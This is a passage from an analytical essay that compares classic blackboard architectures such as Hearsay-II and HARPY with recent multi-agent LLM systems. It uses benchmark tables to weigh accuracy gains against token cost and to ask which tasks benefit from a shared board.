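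HARPY built on Dragon, a slower system that Carnegie-Mellon demonstrated in 1974. Dragon also compiled its knowledge into a network, but it searched every path. Over a range of tasks, it took 5 to 10 times as long as Hearsay-I and got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with Hearsay-I's 69 percent. HARPY kept the network but searched only the promising part of it.

Erman and colleagues concluded that a blackboard is useful while nobody has a good specific method for a problem. Choosing among possible actions takes time and elaborate machinery. Once developers find a method that works, they can compile it and run it directly, and may no longer need the blackboard's flexibility.

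To compile HARPY's network, the developers had to express all of its knowledge in one restricted form, and the network grew quickly with the complexity of the language. Hearsay-II could try to respond to a sentence even if it did not fit a predefined grammar. Erman and colleagues therefore expected HARPY's design to have difficulty with harder tasks, and predicted that developers would increasingly choose blackboards.

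Speech recognition moved from blackboards to hidden Markov models in the 1980s. These were statistical networks of the kind that Dragon had introduced, and the field did not return to blackboards as vocabularies grew. Researchers still used blackboards for planning, image interpretation and tracking, but the design never became a standard way to build software. It survived mainly in specialised systems such as the furnace adviser that Corkill described.

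### What the LLM blackboards gained

LbMAS can also be compared with a single language model, which can attempt every question that the LbMAS agents discuss. Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six benchmarks, using its usual mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B agents. The table compares its results with those of each model working alone and reasoning step by step. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and the BBH task is about dates.

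| Benchmark | LbMAS | Qwen alone | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4% | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.4% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.0% | 44.9% | 35.4% |
| BBH date understanding | 90.0% | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Average | 81.7% | 80.1% | 74.6% |

Han and Zhang report that LbMAS scored 4.33 points higher than single models, which is the average of a 7.1-point lead over Llama and a 1.6-point lead over Qwen. That average is a reasonable measure of what the mixture of models gained by working together, but a user could have chosen Qwen alone and given up only the smaller lead. Almost all of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where LbMAS answered 18 more of the 198 questions correctly than Qwen did.

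LbMAS was also tested on the two mathematics benchmarks with a single model for all agents. On MATH, the board raised accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 percent with Qwen but lowered it from 62.2 to 58.4 percent with Llama. On GSM8K, it also helped Qwen and hurt Llama. Llama, the weaker model, may have been less able to tell good contributions from bad ones, though two models are too few to establish that.

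The token budgets were not equal. LbMAS used about 9,400 tokens per MATH question, and Han and Zhang compare token use only among multi-agent systems, where LbMAS had the highest accuracy and the second-lowest token use. A fairer test would have Qwen answer each question several times with step-by-step reasoning, then take a vote. The voting method in their comparison scored only 36.0 percent on MATH, between the scores of the two models without such reasoning (26.0 and 40.2 percent), so it apparently voted on answers produced without step-by-step reasoning.

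The case for a shared board is stronger in Google's data-discovery system, because its task involves more files than one agent can read. Salemi and colleagues compared the system with three other designs. The first put all the available files into a single prompt. The second used a search program to select five files for one main agent, which could also ask for a web search. In the third, a main agent assigned work to helpers by name. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

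| Design | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files in one prompt | 7.7% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| One main agent with five retrieved files | 18.5% | 23.0% | 3.9% |
| Main agent assigns work to helpers | 24.0% | 27.6% | 5.0% |
| Helpers respond to requests on a board | 28.5% | 31.4% | 7.9% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the board scored nearly 21 points more than the single prompt. About 11 of those points, or about half the gain, came from the simplest improvement, which was to select fewer files for one agent to read. Using helpers that had studied the files added another 5.5 points, and letting the helpers volunteer added the last 4.5.

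Helpers made the biggest difference to finding the right files. On a 0-to-1 scale that penalises missing and unnecessary files, the retrieval program scored 0.25, assigned helpers 0.51 and volunteers 0.56.

These budgets were also unequal, with the board costing 2.3 times as much per question as retrieval and 1.8 times as much as assignment. Salemi and colleagues measured these costs only on KramaBench, but compared them with gains averaged over all three benchmarks, which were 54 percent over retrieval and 19 percent over assignment. On KramaBench alone the gains were 33 and 17 percent, so each point of score cost about 1.7 times as much as with retrieval and 1.5 times as much as with assignment. The extra cost may be justified when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. When answers are easy to check, another option is to run the retrieval agent twice, which would cost less than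 running the board once.

### One agent or several at equal cost

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that many reported gains from teams come from extra computation. They limited the total number of reasoning tokens each system could use. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while a team had to divide it.

Their theoretical argument starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that one agent writes for another after reading *C*. Then

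*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a document states that a contract ended in March but was then extended by a year, and the message mentions only March, the reader of the message cannot recover the extension. A single agent with the document could always write the same message for itself and answer from that. With ideal use of its context, it can therefore do at least as well as the team.

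The argument assumes that one agent can hold all of *C*, which is not true for a collection of 1,556 files. It also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the text, but real models overlook things, especially in long or confusing prompts.

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks that require several linked facts. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, a different agent worked on each step, and another agent combined the results. The table gives average accuracy across all models and both benchmarks.

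| Reasoning budget in tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Agents with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela disregarded the smallest token budget because it allowed too few tokens for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average score, although debate and separate roles scored almost as high at 10,000. Debate sometimes scored higher than the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 47.0 percent on MuSiQue, against 41.9 for the single agent. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5.

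The budget counted only reasoning tokens, so it excluded those the teams used to reread the question and one another's messages. The single agents also used fewer of the tokens they were allowed. Comparing total tokens would probably have favoured the single agents more.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. That sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted from the question.

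Tran and Kiela then damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 percent the sequential team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Dividing the work seems to help when misleading text leads a single line of reasoning into error, and to help less when there is only more to read.

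Agents that use tools are different, because each action can bring in new information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six tool-use benchmarks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work, the decentralised team debated, and the hybrid team combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

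| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
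| PlanCraft: planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 percent. The best-team column makes the teams look better than they would in practice, because a developer has to choose a design before seeing the results.

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe lookup, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations. This gave the orchestrator material that a single agent working in sequence had not reached.

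Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent. That may account for part of the loss on PlanCraft. But the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, so their losses came despite extra computation. The extra computation may also explain some of their gain on Finance Agent.

A statistical model fitted to the results suggests that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it is the ratio of two estimated effects and the one in the numerator was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Workbench is also an exception, since one team of agents improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 63 percent of tasks.

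None of the four teams used a blackboard. Kim and colleagues thought classical blackboards were hard to apply to LLM agents because they assume structured messages, although LbMAS and Google's system work largely with ordinary language. Their results show which tasks divide well, but not whether a board would have reduced the overhead of dividing them.

### Cognition and Anthropic in 2025

Two companies published apparently opposite advice within days of each other in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that every action involves decisions an agent does not write down, so agents that work separately will make incompatible ones. In its example, two agents build parts of a simple bird game. One draws scenery that belongs in a different game, and the other makes a bird that does not match it. Cognition recommended a single agent that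 works through the task in order, with a separate model to condense the record when it becomes too long.

Anthropic's "How we built our multi-agent research system" describes a lead agent that sends several others to search for information at the same time. On Anthropic's own research questions, this system scored 90 percent higher than a single agent running on the lead agent's model. It also used far more computation, and Tran and Kiela cite the article for the view that this explains much of the advantage. Such teams used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

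The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Search results from different agents can be put side by side, but the parts of a program have to fit together. Anthropic itself thought most coding was a poor match for teams at the time, because it offered fewer tasks that agents could do in parallel. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since teams gained most on financial research and nothing on software repair.

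A shared board partly answers Cognition's objection. The coding agents in Barcelona posted their plans, so other agents could read a decision before it appeared in the code. But an agent can post only the decisions it is aware of, and its choice of an art style may never appear in a plan.

### Large teams in 2026

Teams of agents have since written large programs together. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a C compiler from scratch in a shared codebase, without active human intervention. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Cognition had expected separate agents to have difficulty keeping the parts of such a program compatible.

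Mathematics has produced even larger examples. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete proof of the theorem in which a computer checked every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in the formal language Lean. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced the proof again, using general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Formalising the proof with the new models took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Because the team also had more than ten times as many agents and a better model, we cannot tell from the shorter time how much the database contributed.

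Formal proof suits a shared store unusually well. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate theorem, any agent can use it without knowing who proved it or how, and it never goes out of date. This removes nearly all the problems of false and stale entries, although agents can still prove theorems that nobody needs or state them in a form that others cannot use.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a definite request and a definite result, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Google's helpers are used like tools, since each one answers a request from the main agent. The agents in LbMAS are closer to peers, though a selector decides which of them speak and they exist for only one question.

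### Which tasks gain from a board

Designers have usually chosen blackboards for tasks where the knowledge can be separated, there is more material than one module can handle, partial results can be reused, and the order of steps is uncertain. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Of the conditions that favor a shared board, separate knowledge has the strongest support. Teams gained most when each agent could learn something the others had not seen, as with company filings in Finance Agent and groups of files in Google's system. They gained little or nothing when every agent had the same text, as in LbMAS and Tran and Kiela's experiments. It must also be impractical to combine the knowledge in advance. HARPY's developers had separate knowledge of grammar, pronunciation and word boundaries, but they could merge it beforehand, so they did not need a board.

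Having more material than fits in one context window is a good reason to divide the reading, but it doesn't always justify a board. In Google's experiments, retrieval alone more than doubled the single prompt's score. Letting helpers volunteer instead of assigning them brought the largest relative gains in two of the largest collections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the score by 70 percent on DA-Code, which has 145 files, and more than doubled it on the astronomy files. Salemi and colleagues report a gain of 211 percent for astronomy, but that seems to be the new score as a percentage of the old one. The Fermat proof is an extreme case, since its 13 million lines would come to 130 million tokens at ten tokens a line, more than a hundred times a context window of one million tokens.

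Reusable partial results matter most when many agents need the same ones. The Fermat proof averaged about 440 lines for each intermediate theorem, so an agent could work on one theorem at a time and rely on others without repeating their proofs. Hearsay-II benefited less, when two searches met at the word ANY. PlanCraft had almost nothing to reuse, because each step was quick and depended on the one before. These are only examples. To measure the value of reuse, researchers would have to run the same team on the same task, with and without access to one another's results, at equal cost. The PatchBoard tests come closest, but they compare different kinds of board.

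Uncertainty about the order of steps is the weakest reason to use a shared board. It favours flexible control over a fixed sequence, as Hearsay-II's developers found when they removed the scheduler's priorities. But a single LLM agent is already flexible, since it chooses its next action after each result. On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent can't know in advance which website will have the answer, the best team improved on the single agent by only 9 percent. HARPY worked without flexible control because its fixed left-to-right search was fast enough to keep many alternatives open.
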